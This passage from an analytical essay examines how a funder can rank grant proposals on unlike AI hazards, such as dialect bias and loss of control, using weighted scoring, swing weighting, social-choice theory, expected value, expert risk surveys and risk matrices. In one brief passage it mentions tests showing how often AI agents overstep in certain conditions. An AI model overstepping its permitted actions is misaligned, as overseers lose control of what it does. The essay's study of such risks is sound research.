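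Whether points stand for equal multiples or equal amounts can change which project wins, even when reviewers agree on the facts. Suppose all the reviewers think the bias project would prevent 20 units of harm and the oversight project 10, and no other scores change. The bias project wins by 3.46 to 3.42 if points stand for equal multiples, but the oversight project wins by 2.96 to 2.88 if they stand for equal amounts, because the difference in harm is very small on that scale.

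A weighted sum also doesn't account for the way the value of a high impact score depends on feasibility, since a project that can't succeed prevents no harm. A proposal with a 1 for feasibility and a 5 for everything else would total 4.40 and beat both projects in the example. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which British civil servants use, warns that a weighted sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria stays the same whatever the score on a third. According to the guide, one sign that this condition isn't met is that people asked for a preference say "it depends" on another criterion. A reviewer could fairly say that about impact and feasibility.

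Totals of this kind also can't show how much good a program gets for its money. The Government Analysis Function stresses that only the differences between totals are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. Suppose one project scores 4.0 and costs $140,000, the October call's maximum, while another scores 3.0 and costs $100,000. The cheaper project scores slightly higher per dollar. But if the reviewers had used a scale from 0 to 4, the same judgments would have produced totals of 3.0 and 2.0, and the more expensive project would score higher per dollar.

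### What a weight means

CIFAR's weights make societal impact count more than twice as much as feasibility in the ranking only if scores on the two criteria vary equally. Suppose every proposal in a round scores 3 or 4 for impact, while feasibility scores range from 1 to 5. Two proposals can then differ by at most 0.35 points on impact but by up to 0.60 on feasibility, so feasibility has more influence on the ranking despite its smaller weight. In the worked example, the applicants' research excellence has no influence because both teams score 4.

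*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British government's manual for judging public spending, uses the example of a family buying a car to explain how to set weights. Safety is important, but if all the cars on offer are about equally safe, it should have a low weight because it hardly distinguishes them. The guidance therefore forbids analysts to set weights by importance alone. It also rules out what it calls simple scoring and weighting for these decisions, citing a "lack of transparency and objectivity". These rules cover British government spending options, not a Canadian charity's, but the reasoning applies to any weighted sum.

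The recommended alternative is swing weighting. The decision-makers describe the worst and best levels on each criterion, then ask which move from worst to best, or "swing", would be worth the most to them. They give that swing 100 points and rate every other swing against it, so a swing worth half as much gets 50. They then divide each rating by the sum of all the ratings to get weights that add up to 1.

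Suppose a panel rates the swing in impact at 100, the swings in originality and feasibility at 40 each, and the swings in applicants and multidisciplinarity at 10 each. Dividing each rating by their sum, 200, gives weights of 50%, 20%, 20%, 5% and 5%. The bias project now totals 4.00 and the oversight project totals 1.95 + 0.50x, so the oversight project needs an impact score, x, above 4.1 to win. A score of 4 was enough under CIFAR's weights but is too low here, even though impact carries half the weight. The oversight project does worse against the bias project because originality, its strongest criterion, now counts for less and feasibility counts for more.

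Swing weighting also reveals an assumption about how much harms differ in size. Suppose that a project's value is the harm it would prevent multiplied by its chance of success, and that each additional point on either scale multiplies the quantity it measures by a constant factor. Suppose also that the chance of success rises from 20% at a feasibility score of 1 to 90% at a score of 5, a 4.5-fold difference. On these two criteria alone, CIFAR's weights of 35 for impact and 15 for feasibility then rank proposals correctly only if a top impact score represents about 33 times as much harm as a bottom one. If harms in the pool differ a thousandfold, impact should have about 4.6 times the weight of feasibility, instead of 2.3 times.

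A funder that publishes its weights in a call for proposals has to choose them before it sees any, so it can't know how far the scores will spread. It can instead describe in advance what a 1 and a 5 mean on each criterion, then weight the criterion by how much the difference between them matters. For societal impact, the descriptions would have to cover both a speech tool that doesn't work for speakers of a dialect and an agent that nobody can stop, and writing them would force the funder to compare the two hazards openly.

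Under the British guidance, analysts also test whether changing the weights changes the ranking. In its made-up example, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others by five percentage points each makes the first and second options switch places. In the Canadian example, if the weights for originality and impact were swapped, the oversight project would need an impact score of only 2.8, so a 3 would be enough to win.

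### Standardizing scores within a category

Suppose a funder notices that proposals on loss of control score lower on average than proposals on bias, and suspects the reviewers of being unfair to them. It could standardize the scores within each category:

standardized score = (score − category average) ÷ category standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average. If bias proposals average 3.8 and control proposals 3.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both categories, the bias project's score of 3.90 becomes (3.90 − 3.8) / 0.4, or 0.25. The oversight project, with an impact score of 3 and a total of 3.65, becomes (3.65 − 3.3) / 0.4, or about 0.88. Standardization therefore moves the oversight project from below the bias project to well above it.

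The correction is right if the half-point gap came entirely from unfair scoring. But a category's average also reflects how good its proposals are and how much the hazard matters, and subtracting the average removes those differences too. Standardization assumes that the two categories deserve equal average scores, and much of the panel's job was to work out whether they do. Dividing by the standard deviation also assumes that a proposal a given number of standard deviations above its category's average is equally impressive in either category.

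Standardizing scores within each category also makes a proposal's score depend on who else applied. If there were ten control proposals and five more arrived that each scored 2.0, the oversight project's standardized score would rise from 0.88 to 1.13. A category could therefore gain by attracting weak applications. Rating the best proposal in each category at 100 and the worst at 0 would have a similar effect, since the best bias project and the best control project would both score 100 regardless of how they compared with each other.

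Standardization is easier to defend when different people score the two categories and some are simply stricter. Morreau (2016), in *Grading in Groups*, gives an example with two job candidates and two tests. Jill's marks are 89% and 64%, and Jack's are 63% and 88%, so Jill is slightly ahead overall. But the first test's grader gives a B for anything above 60%, while the second's requires 85% for a B and gives a D for marks as high as 65%. Jack gets two Bs and Jill gets a B and a D, so anyone who sees only the letters will hire Jack. A funder with good evidence that its reviewers differ in this way should correct for it, but a low average for one hazard is not such evidence by itself.

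### Commensuration bias

Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, argues that combining separate scores into an overall judgment is itself a source of bias. A reviewer might weigh the criteria differently for different applicants, out of habit or prejudice. Lee is more interested in a bias that can exist even when every reviewer is evenhanded. She considers reviewers' weights biased if, over many decisions, they keep a funder from achieving its goals.

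Her main example in grant review is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research. NIH asks reviewers for scores on five criteria and an overall score, and lets them weigh the criteria "as they see fit". In an analysis of 32,546 applications from 2010, a one-point change in the score for approach, meaning the research methods, went with a 6.7-point change in the overall score, with the other criteria held constant. A one-point change in the score for innovation went with a change of only 1.4 points.

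Lee points out that those figures look impossible on a scale from 1 to 9. The likely reason is that NIH multiplies the average overall score by ten before reporting it. The important figure is the ratio, which is nearly five to one in favor of methods. Lee counts this as commensuration bias because NIH names creative discoveries among its goals. But the figures are only correlations. A reviewer who dislikes a proposal for some other reason may mark down its methods to justify a low overall score, which would make the analysis exaggerate how much methods count.

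New ideas may lose out because their methods are unproven. Lee cites a survey of 288 NIH reviewers in which the most innovative projects were also the ones that relied on unproven or difficult techniques, so high scores for innovation tended to come with low scores for methods. This problem is severe for work on controlling AI systems that don't exist yet, because nobody can show that a method works on them.

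Lee's definition is hard to apply to a program like Canada's because it requires a goal to judge the weights against. NIH says it wants innovation, so one can argue that its reviewers give innovation too little weight. CIFAR's funding agreement calls for research on AI safety but sets no amount for any hazard. A critic who thinks the program gives feasibility too much weight, and so favors present harms, has to say what they think the program should achieve.

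CIFAR's published weights would stop a reviewer from counting feasibility twice, but not from getting the same result by lowering the impact score. Some evidence suggests that bias can enter when reviewers score the separate criteria. *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Heesen 2022) reports that a 2020 study of NIH reviews looked for commensuration bias against Black applicants and found little. The scores on the separate criteria already accounted for the racial gap in overall scores, so a fixed formula would have preserved the gap.

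Lee suggests several remedies but doesn't test them. A funder can tell reviewers how to weigh the criteria, or set aside some grants for proposals that do very well on a criterion that reviewers neglect. It can also use fewer grades, which produces more ties for staff to break according to the funder's priorities. But staff may not use this power. Program officers at the US National Science Foundation reported spending 1 to 3% of their resources on highly innovative proposals with lower scores, though they had the authority to spend more. Funding a larger share of applicants may also help. Lee cites a comparison of Norwegian grant programs in which reviewers and staff considered novelty more where success rates were higher.

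### Heesen's impossibility argument

Heesen goes further than Lee and argues that grant review, as funders such as NIH organize it, can hardly avoid commensuration bias. He adapts the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about combining voters' rankings of candidates into one ranking. Heesen treats each criterion as a voter and each proposal as a candidate.

He thinks reviewers can say that one proposal is more original than another, and perhaps that the gap is large, but can't sensibly say that one is twice as original as the other. He also thinks that scores on different criteria are not comparable. A reviewer who gives a proposal a 4 for both originality and feasibility isn't claiming that it is exactly as original as it is feasible.

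If Heesen is right, stretching the scale of one criterion changes nothing real, so it shouldn't change the ranking. But it can change a ranking based on a weighted sum. When x is 4, the oversight project leads the bias project by 0.10. If each step on the feasibility scale were one and a half times as large, the bias project's advantage on feasibility would grow from 0.30 to 0.45, and it would win by 0.05 overall.

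He then sets four conditions for any rule that turns one reviewer's scores into a ranking. One of them, universal domain, is that the rule must work for every possible combination of scores. Grant review seems to need this, because scoring is partly subjective and no funder can rule out in advance a combination such as a brilliant idea from a weak team. A funder also can't refuse to rank a proposal because its scores are an odd mixture.

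Under the weak Pareto condition, a proposal that scores higher than another on every criterion must rank higher overall. A reviewer who ranked it lower would have let something other than the criteria affect the result, such as the applicant's sex or university.

Heesen's third condition, non-dominance, is that no single criterion may settle every comparison in which two proposals differ on it. If a higher impact score always meant a higher rank, the other four scores would only break ties, and CIFAR would have little reason to collect them.

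The last condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the order of two proposals may depend only on their scores. This follows from the common idea that a proposal has a merit of its own, which a reviewer can judge by reading it. NIH has advised its reviewers, "Don't compare one application to another".

The economist Amartya Sen's more general form of Arrow's theorem states that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are at least three proposals and the scores have the limits Heesen describes. The problem can arise, for example, when a reviewer ranks three projects by counting the criteria on which one beats another.

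| Rank | Originality | Impact | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bias | Oversight | Deepfakes |
| 2 | Oversight | Deepfakes | Bias |
| 3 | Deepfakes | Bias | Oversight |

The bias project beats the oversight project on two of the three criteria, and the oversight project beats the deepfake project on two. But the deepfake project beats the bias project on two, so the ranking runs in a circle. The theorem shows that more elaborate rules can't satisfy all the conditions either. Heesen concludes that a reviewer has to violate at least one condition, and he counts each violation as a form of commensuration bias.

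Independence is the condition that a program with a mixed budget has most reason to reject. If five strong proposals on dialect bias are already near the top of the list, a reviewer might reasonably prefer a proposal on oversight to a sixth on dialect bias. Heesen sympathizes, but he answers that a good reason for preferring a proposal belongs among the criteria. The funder could add a criterion for how much a project differs from the rest. If reviewers can't name such a reason, their preference is a bias. None of CIFAR's five criteria covers the balance between hazards, so adding one that does would make a panel's reasons easier to see. The theorem would still apply with six criteria.

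Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem of combining scores on unlike criteria. Instructions can get reviewers to use a scale in roughly the same way, which makes it reasonable to average their overall scores. But List (2004), in *Multidimensional welfare aggregation*, shows that when several people judge several dimensions, whether a good rule exists depends on comparability across the dimensions as well as across the people. Heesen applies this result to grant panels and finds that no good rule exists if scores are comparable only across reviewers.

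The argument shows that a panel can't turn scores into a ranking without a further judgment about how much one criterion is worth in terms of another. It doesn't show that any particular round of grants went wrong. Some breaches of the conditions may be harmless, and Heesen accepts that they aren't all equally bad.

### Ways out of the impossibility

The most direct response is to make that judgment. If scores on different criteria are comparable, CIFAR's weighted sum meets all four of Heesen's conditions. It works for any combination of scores and always favors a proposal that is better on every criterion. Impact doesn't dominate, because the other criteria together carry 65% of the weight, and each total depends only on the proposal's own scores. Whether the formula is sound therefore depends on its weights, which make one point of impact count as much as 1.4 points of originality.

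Heesen doubts that reviewers regard their scores as comparable in this way, and he is probably right about scores they give without further instructions. Swing weighting meets part of his objection, because the funder chooses which improvement they would rather have and doesn't have to judge whether a project is more original than feasible. Similarly, someone renting an apartment can't say whether it is more spacious than it is cheap, but can decide whether a second bedroom is worth another $300 a month. People may make such choices badly or disagree about them, but the choices are still meaningful.

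Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, defend overall judgments without claiming that unlike dimensions are comparable. They object to the requirement that a ranking stay the same when someone stretches one scale. The requirement is plainly right if the stretching only changes the units, as in a switch from pounds to kilograms. But the standard mathematics represents a real change, such as every object becoming heavier, in the same way as a change of units, and there is no general reason why a ranking should ignore real changes. Once the units are fixed, the theorem no longer applies and many rules for combining scores become possible. Hedden and Nebel don't recommend any of them, so their argument shows that a panel can combine unlike criteria coherently, but not how much weight to give each.

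To fix the units, a funder would have to write down what each score means. Verbal labels help only a little. One British research council defines a grade of 4 as a "very good proposal" with high international standards of scholarship, but Morreau observes that people disagree about phrases like "very good" as much as about the grades themselves. He finds that group grading is reliable when everyone has the same thresholds, but can mislead badly when nobody knows the others' thresholds.

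A panel could also use one set of grades, from poor to excellent, for all the criteria. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) studies this approach for scientists choosing between theories. With common grades, Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds, and infinitely many rules are acceptable, including weighted sums. But he argues that nothing justifies the points a weighted sum assigns to the grades, and that one mistaken grade can shift an average a long way. He prefers a rule that takes the median grade and breaks ties using the grades on either side of it.

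In the Canadian example, the median rule would make the impact score even more decisive. The bias project's weighted median is 4. The oversight project's median equals its impact score whenever that score is 3 or higher, because its other scores lie on both sides and none carries enough weight to move the median. The oversight project therefore loses with an impact score of 3, wins on the tiebreak with a 4, and wins outright with a 5. The median protects a ranking against a stray error on a minor criterion, but here the doubtful score is on the criterion with the most weight.

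The theorem also requires at least three proposals, so it doesn't apply to a reviewer who has only two left. With two, counting the criteria each proposal wins can't produce a circle, but it can still lead to a poor decision because a tiny advantage counts as much as a huge one. If the oversight project had an impact score of 5, it would tie with the bias project at two criteria each, although the weighted sum puts the oversight project ahead by 4.35 to 3.90. Most rounds have far more than two proposals, so someone else has usually ranked a long list before only two are left.

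Some philosophers would narrow the range of scores that a rule has to handle, because they think certain combinations never occur. That might work for closely linked criteria, but it is unlikely to work for a program with a mixed budget, where the difficult cases are proposals with mixed scores, such as very high impact and doubtful feasibility. A funder could instead rank proposals by impact and use the other criteria only to break ties. That would suit a program that aimed only to prevent as much harm as possible, but the ranking would then depend on the score that reviewers can check least.

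A panel could also accept an incomplete ranking, placing one project above another only when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Under this rule, neither project in the example ranks above the other, whatever the oversight project's impact score, because the oversight project is ahead on originality and the bias project on feasibility. Boyer-Kassem accepts that a person who has to pursue one theory needs a full ranking, while someone who funds research may be able to divide the money. A panel with a single grant can't divide it, but could admit that the scores don't settle the matter and choose in some other way.

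A funder could also multiply instead of adding. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) consider this rule in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, which addresses the same problem for words whose meaning depends on several dimensions. Multiplication needs no common unit, because changing the unit of one criterion changes every proposal's result by the same factor and so doesn't affect the ranking. It also deals with the hopeless project, since a zero chance of success makes the whole product zero. But it works only for quantities with a true zero, such as a probability or a number of people harmed. Scores from 1 to 5 have no true zero, so reviewers would have to estimate the harm itself, in lives, money or some other unit.

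## Estimating the value of projects on unlike harms

The usual way to value a project without scoring it is to estimate its expected value, the average result that a choice would have if someone could make it many times over. For a research project, it is the product of four numbers:

expected value = size of the harm × probability of the harm × share of the harm that the research would prevent × chance that the research succeeds and people use it

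The formula lets reviewers argue about one number at a time. But an error in any of its four numbers changes the estimate by the same factor, so a probability that is a hundred times too high makes the project's estimated value a hundred times too high.

### Two invented projects

Suppose two projects cost the same. All the figures here are invented. The first addresses bias that does $10 million of harm a year. The harm already occurs, so its probability is 100%. The project has a 50% chance of succeeding and being adopted, in which case it cuts the harm by 5% for four years:

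$10 million × 4 years × 100% × 5% × 50% = $1 million

The second project addresses a loss of control that would cost $10 trillion. It has a 10% chance of producing something that laboratories use, which would lower the risk by one part in 10,000. On average, the project lowers the risk by one part in 100,000, so its value is $100 million multiplied by the probability of loss of control.

| Probability of the $10 trillion loss | Value of the control project | Compared with the bias project |
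|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10,000 | One hundredth as much |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | One tenth as much |
| 1% | $1 million | Equal |
| 10% | $10 million | Ten times as much |

Two reviewers who agree about everything except this probability can therefore give estimates of the project's value that differ by a factor of a thousand. The other inputs matter just as much. If the control project lowered the risk by only one part in a million, the two projects would be equally valuable at a probability of 10% instead of 1%.

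### Which inputs anyone can measure

Error rates alone are not enough to value the bias project, because the formula requires an estimate of the harm those errors cause. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in three rounds, showing them each other's answers between rounds. One expert wrote that AI bias in hiring, insurance and lending surely costs more than $2 billion a year, but gave no calculation. Another asked whether to measure the harm in absolute terms or against what would happen without AI. The choice matters for a speech tool that serves some speakers badly, because the alternative might be a fair human clerk, a prejudiced one or no service at all.

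Cybercrime has better figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* cites nearly $21 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025, though that includes cyber-enabled crime that didn't involve AI. The median expert in its survey expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference is a rough estimate of what faster progress would add to one present harm.

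A funder can estimate how likely a project's results are to be used by checking who uses the results of grants it made a few years ago. It can also test whether an oversight method works on today's agents. But nobody can measure how likely a full loss of control is or how much one project would lower that risk.

Saeri and colleagues come closest to estimating how much of the risk people could prevent. The experts they surveyed put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2030 at about 17% if organizations and governments carry on as now, and at 9% if they take practical, cost-effective precautions. But the experts may have pictured different precautions, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask them which ones would work. The eight-point drop is also the estimated effect of a worldwide effort, so a reviewer can't use it to work out whether one grant would remove a thousandth of the risk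 or a billionth.

The size of the loss depends partly on what we count. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, multiplies $5 million per life by the world's population. With 8 billion people, that comes to $40 quadrillion, or 4,000 times the loss in the example. The control project would then match the bias project at a probability of one in 400,000.

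Even a common scale for harms requires choices about which harms to put on the same level. Saeri and colleagues gave experts a scale on which a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as "systemic oppression at global scale". They acknowledge that harms on the same level might not be equally bad.

### What experts say about the probability

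*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 661 AI researchers estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.4%. The middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points.

A different group of 1,321 researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI advances of any kind would lead to the same outcome. A disaster from loss of control is only one kind of AI disaster, so it can't be more likely than AI disasters overall. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part.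 He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that questions like these promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey about a narrower event: a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The survey closed before the incidents of July. These estimates include catastrophes in which people misuse AI, so the chance of one due to loss of control must be lower.

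The widest gap is in the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which reports on 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events), put it at 0.12%. The control project in the example would be worth $20 million using the first estimate and $120,000 using the second.

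| Estimate | Who gave it | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Median 10%, mean 19.4% | 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment because people can't control AI, no deadline |
| 20% and 0.12% | Concerned and skeptical groups, 22 people in all | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 |
| Mean of about 17%, or 9% with precautions | Experts on misalignment, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from misaligned AI by 2030 |
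| Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid | AI experts, May and June 2026 | More than 10% of people killed by an AI catastrophe by 2100 |

Reviewers shouldn't average these figures, because the events differ so much; a loss of $100 billion is a hundredth of the loss in the example. Reviewers also can't add up the separate risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, because MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns that the categories overlap.

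It is also unclear which forecasters to believe. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys about these outcomes may be unusually worried. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and no one has a track record of forecasting catastrophes as far ahead as 2100.

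Asking AI models doesn't settle the matter either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to the survey question about AI advances of any kind. The median answer was 10%, and nine tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much of the same text, probably including surveys like these, so their answers are not independent.

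### Ranges and the value of finding out

A sensitivity range is the simplest response to this uncertainty. The funder calculates the project's value at the lowest and highest plausible inputs and checks whether the decision changes. With probabilities from 0.12% to 20%, the control project is worth between $120,000 and $20 million. If the share of the risk it removes could also be ten times lower or higher than assumed, the project is worth between $12,000 and $200 million.

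A range shows how little the funder knows and which disagreements matter to the decision. If the control project were worth less than the alternative even at a 20% probability, the panel could stop arguing about probability. But here the range includes the probability at which the two projects are worth the same, so the funder still has to choose. The arithmetic mean of the two groups' probabilities is about 10%, which makes the control project worth $10 million. The geometric mean, which treats the estimates as multiples of each other, is about 1.5%, which makes it worth $1.5 million. The panel would therefore still disagree, but about which average to use.

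The funder could instead pay to learn more before it chooses. The value of information is the expected gain from being able to change a decision. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 95% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 5% chance that it is 10%. The control project is then worth $509,500 on average, so the funder picks the bias project and expects $1 million. If it could learn the true risk first, it would switch to control in the 5% of cases where the risk is high:

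0.95 × $1 million + 0.05 × $10 million = $1.45 million

Perfect information would be worth the difference, $450,000. A study that gave the wrong answer one time in five would still be worth about $172,000, because the funder would follow its result either way. Such studies are worth more if many later grants depend on the same answer. The funder will also learn some of this information without a study. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated that the risk is five times higher if AI progress is rapid by 2030, and by then the funder will know how fast it was.

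No available study would reveal the probability of a full loss of control, even with an error rate of one in five. AISI's tests showed how often certain agents overstep in certain conditions, which is useful but doesn't give that probability. Discussion doesn't settle it either, since the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe after three rounds of reading each other's reasons. Waiting is also risky if the research has to be ready before the danger arrives.

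### Rules for the worst case

When nobody trusts the probabilities, a funder can use a rule based on the worst case. Not all such rules favor work on loss of control. Suppose the risk is either 0.01% or 10%, and the funder won't say which is more likely. Its regret is the value it would lose by picking the wrong project.

| | Value if the risk is 0.01% | Value if the risk is 10% | Largest regret |
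|---|---|---|---|
| Bias project | $1 million | $1 million | $9 million |
| Control project | $10,000 | $10 million | $990,000 |

A funder that wants the best guaranteed value picks the bias project, which is worth $1 million in either case. A funder that wants to minimize its largest possible regret picks the control project, and so does one that assumes the high-risk case is true. A milder rule is to give the high-risk case a fixed weight in the average regardless of the evidence, and any weight above about 10% favors the control project.

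The best reason to use the more cautious rules is that some harms are irreversible. A funder that neglects dialect bias this year can correct the mistake next year, but nobody can correct a permanent loss of control. The objection is that whoever writes the list of cases can determine the result. With the low estimate fixed at 0.01%, the regret rule favors control only if the high estimate is above about 2%, so an advocate for either side could get the result they want by adjusting the high estimate. A cautious rule can also justify funding work on almost any frightening scenario, and several such scenarios may compete for the same grant.

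### When tiny probabilities take over

A large enough harm can make a project look valuable at almost any probability. *The Black Hole Case* first considers living people, then future ones, and values a year of life at $129,000. If the loss were a thousand years of life for each of 8 billion people, instead of $10 trillion, it would be worth about $1 quintillion. The control project would then be as valuable as the bias project if the risk were about one in ten million. The choice between them would depend on whether the risk was one in ten million or one in a billion, and no one can tell those apart.

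Funders could limit this by ignoring risks below a threshold or by capping how much any single harm can count. The argument for limits is that estimates of very small probabilities are mostly guesswork. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or *ARCHES* (2020), lists trouble with rare and unprecedented events among the reasons people plan badly for extinction. A project could also increase the risk it was meant to reduce. If a monitoring method led a laboratory to release a system it would otherwise have held back, the project might raise the risk by more than one part in 100,000.

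*The Black Hole Case* argues against one such limit. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner had used a lower value for a life when the chance of losing it was small. The article objects that a life "does not vary in value with the probability that it will be extinguished". Someone can also get around a probability threshold by splitting a 1% risk into a thousand scenarios that each fall below it.

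A funder that applies a threshold to loss of control also has to specify which probability it means. Most of the expert estimates above are between 2% and 20%, but a single project changes the risk by far less. At a 10% risk, the control project changes the probability of disaster by one in a million. A funder that ignored differences that small would have to reject every modest contribution to a large problem, even if 100,000 of them together could solve it. It would be more sensible to apply the threshold to the probability of the hazard and then judge the project's contribution separately.

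### Why a risk matrix can rank hazards wrongly

Governments that compare unlike hazards often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), published by the UK government, shows a five-by-five grid. Its likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25% and above 25%, and impact runs from minor to catastrophic. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years and malicious threats over two. Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. The register rates a future pandemic as catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5 to 25%.

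Loss of control is not on the grid. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method. When a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), pointed to that classification. Cyberattacks, another AI hazard, do appear on the grid, so a research funder that copied the register's priorities would include them and leave out loss of control.

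A funder that drew its own grid would have to choose a likelihood band for loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow, which is in the lowest band, and at 1% if progress is rapid, which is on the boundary between the second and third. Saeri and colleagues report a 17% chance of a smaller catastrophe, which would fall in the fourth band.

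A grid can also rank hazards wrongly even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the fourth level of impact covers losses of $1 billion to $10 billion and the fifth covers $10 billion to $100 billion. One hazard has a 6% chance of causing an $11 billion loss, and another has a 24% chance of causing a $9.9 billion loss. Both probabilities fall in the 5 to 25% band, so the grid ranks the first hazard higher because its impact level is higher. But its expected loss is $660 million, while the second hazard's is almost $2.4 billion.

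*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such errors can be systematic. A 2009 post on the blog Eight to Late explains the proof. The simplest case is a two-by-two grid in which probability and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A hazard is rated low risk if both numbers are below 0.5, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. Its true risk is probability multiplied by severity.

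Suppose that worse hazards are less likely, so that probability always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a probability of 0.35 and a true risk of 0.14, and it falls in the grid's "low" category. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a probability of 0.05 and a true risk of 0.035, but it falls in the "medium" category. The same reversal happens for every such pair, because all the "medium" hazards have true risks below 0.125 and all the "low" ones have true risks above it, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the grid.

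A program with a mixed budget is likely to have this pattern, since bias is common and usually does limited harm in each case, while a full loss of control would be rare and enormously harmful. Some grids do better than Cox's example. The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* describes a logarithmic impact scale, on which each level stands for a multiple of the one below. Its middle likelihood bands also rise by a factor of five. Such a grid can show much larger differences than one with equal steps, but two hazards near the edges of their bands can still be ranked in the wrong order.

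*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* also advises against ranking by category, especially when one risk is many times larger than the rest. A funder can't fully follow this advice, because it would need a probability that experts can't agree on. But it can still write down a range for that probability and see where in the range its decision would change, which the colored cells of a risk matrix don't show.

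A more basic problem is that a matrix ranks hazards, while a research funder has to choose projects. The matrix contains the first two terms of the expected-value formula but not the share of harm a project would prevent or its chance of success, so a terrible hazard ranks high even if no proposal would reduce it. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, adds that working down a priority list can miss the best set of projects when their results are uncertain and linked. For example, two oversight projects might both depend on AI models writing out their reasoning honestly. If the models don't, both projects fail, and a list that scores each project separately can't show that shared risk.

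### Fairness to people harmed now and later

Expected value adds up harm regardless of who suffers it or when. A funder might reasonably care about both for reasons unrelated to probability.

A common view is that people suffering now have a stronger claim than people who might suffer later. For example, a speaker whose dialect a tool can't handle can describe the harm and ask for help. The control project offers each person almost nothing by comparison. If loss of control would kill everyone and the risk were 10%, the project would lower each person's chance of dying by one in a million.

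Across 8 billion people, though, that is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives on average, and those people are no less real because nobody can name them in advance. If the risk is 0.01%, it is equivalent to saving eight lives. The bias project also helps fewer identifiable people than it seems to, since its results arrive after the grant ends and mostly benefit future users. The funder can identify the group that benefits, which makes the project more a matter of justice between groups than of rescuing particular people.

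Dollar figures tend to understate harm to poorer people, because someone with a low wage loses less money when a hiring tool rejects them unfairly. A funder could correct for this with equity weights, which multiply the dollar value of harm to disadvantaged groups. With a weight of three, the bias project in the example is worth $3 million, and the break-even point rises from 1% to 3%. The weight is a moral choice that data cannot determine.

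Considering who bears the harm doesn't always favor spending on present harms. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed judged AI users and the affected public most vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks, and held developers and governments most responsible for preventing them. A loss of control would also harm people who had no say in building the system, and the poorest of them might be the least able to recover.

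Discounting reduces the value of a harm by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a loss in 2050 counts for about half as much as the same loss today, and a loss in 2100 for about a ninth. The bias project's benefits arrive over four years, so its value falls only from $1 million to about $930,000. The projects then tie at about 1.9% instead of 1% if the loss of control would come in 2050, and at about 8.3% if it would come in 2100.

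There are sound reasons to discount future money. People in the future may be richer, so a given sum will matter less to them, and money invested today will grow. Neither reason shows that a death in 2100 is less bad than a death now. *ARCHES* lists unjustified discounting of future lives among the mistakes people make about extinction. A funder could therefore discount money but not lives, though it would have to keep the two separate in its estimates.

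The choice of discount rate matters less if the danger is close. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid-progress scenario, the median chance of catastrophe is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so half the risk comes in the earlier period. Discounting at 3% then cuts the control project's value by about half, which is small compared with the thousandfold disagreement over the probability.

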